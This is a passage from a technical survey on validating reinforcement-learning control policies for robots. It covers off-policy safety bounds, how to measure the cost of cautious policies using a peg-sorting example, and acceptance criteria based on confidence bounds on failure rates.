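Chen and Weng narrow the interval by using a collection of simulators to choose the stakes. Poor simulators widen the interval, but it stays valid because only real outcomes change the wealth. In their experiments, the intervals were about half as wide as those of existing methods, and about a third narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

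Real trials still expose the machine to the untested policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids this by using data from a controller already running safely. Its method, Dejavu, reweights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been than the running controller to take the same actions. Dejavu then calculates an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost and approves the policy only if the bound is below a limit. The guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy.

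Dejavu also limits the probability of ever approving an unsafe policy, however many updates there are. The basic schedule divides a 5% allowance into 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, which never add up to more than 5%.

This approach fails in the peg task if the existing controller always goes to the far box, because its records then contain no attempts at the near one to reweight. If the controller tries the near box 1% of the time and the new policy always would, each recorded attempt gets a weight of about 100, and the bound needs a lot of data. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights, but they warn that a cap low enough to take effect makes the estimated cost too low. The average capped weight should be 1, so a lower value suggests the estimate is unreliable. The method therefore suits small changes to a working controller better than a new choice at the point of commitment.

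### Measuring the cost of caution

A cautious policy falls short of the oracle partly because it is cautious and partly because it isn't given the true context. The designer can separate these effects by also evaluating the policy with the best average return among those that lack the true context. The table does this for the earlier example in which 80% of pegs are small.

| Policy | Small peg | Large peg | Average |
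|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 40 | 25 | 37 |
| Best average (near box) | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| Cautious (far box) | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Not knowing the size lowers the average reward by 5 points per peg, and caution lowers it by another 7. The cautious arm avoids a jam with 20% of pegs, so it gives up 35 points for each jam it prevents. Caution is worthwhile if a jam does more than 35 points' worth of damage beyond the lost reward. The table also shows that measuring each peg first is worth up to 12 points to a cautious operator and 5 to one who cares only about the average.

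Another measure is the loss in average return divided by the gain in the tail. Rajeswaran and colleagues' hopper lost about 0.11 points of average return for each point gained at the 10th percentile, while Rigter and colleagues' car lost about 1.15 for each point gained in its worst 3% of episodes. Because the two ratios are based on different definitions of the tail, they show how much the trade-off can vary but do not rank the methods.

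Both measures need a well-trained comparison policy. On SIRSA's peg scores, the cost of moving from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.5$ is −6.4 points, because the cautious policy also had the higher average. A negative cost is a reason to check whether the average-return policy was trained well.

Reporting the performance lost to caution separately for easy and hard contexts also helps, because an average over both can hide a large loss in the conditions the machine meets most often. GRAM's robot, for example, lost very little in familiar conditions. Behaviour can be easier to interpret than return. For the peg arm, an operator could see how often the caution was unnecessary from the share of small pegs that go to the far box.

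### Acceptance criteria for a safety-critical use

Separate scores for safety and performance can mislead. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. It accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound on the failure rate is at most 5%.

Only two of 12 simulated policies passed when tested without added noise over 10,000 episodes each. One policy for a four-legged robot completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. A policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, so it did not pass either.

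The test conditions matter as much as the threshold. One of the two accepted policies failed in about 3% of episodes when noise affected only its actions, but in 68% when similar noise also affected its observations. GS and colleagues therefore test a grid of conditions and approve a policy only for the region where it passes. Each extra condition gives a policy another chance to pass by luck, so they require higher confidence for each one.

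For a set-conditioned policy, these methods suggest the following criteria:

1. Before the test, write down what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate, the distribution of contexts and the largest acceptable loss of average return. Choose $\alpha$ and the training seed on validation data.
2. Test the exact policy that will go into use, with its identification model running. Include the full training range and sets that are narrow in the identifiable parameters but wide in the others.
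3. Require the upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below the limit for every set. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of 20 sets, with 95% confidence overall, the policy needs 597 episodes per set without a failure, each in a new context.
4. Search separately for failures near known thresholds and at the extremes of the ranges. Reject the policy if the search finds an unacceptable failure at a plausible context, even if random draws never found it.
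5. Compare the policy with the current controller and with a policy trained on the average. If caution costs more than the agreed limit, look first for a way to narrow the uncertainty set.
6. Start on the real machine where a failure does little harm, and use an interval that stays valid under repeated checking. Approve wider use only when the interval meets the limit, and repeat the tests after any change to the policy, the predictors or the machine.

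Testing alone cannot establish that a failure rate is very low. Showing a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million episodes without a failure, which is impractical for most real machines. If a failure could injure someone, the system also needs protection that does not depend on the policy, such as a limit on the arm's force or a barrier around it.
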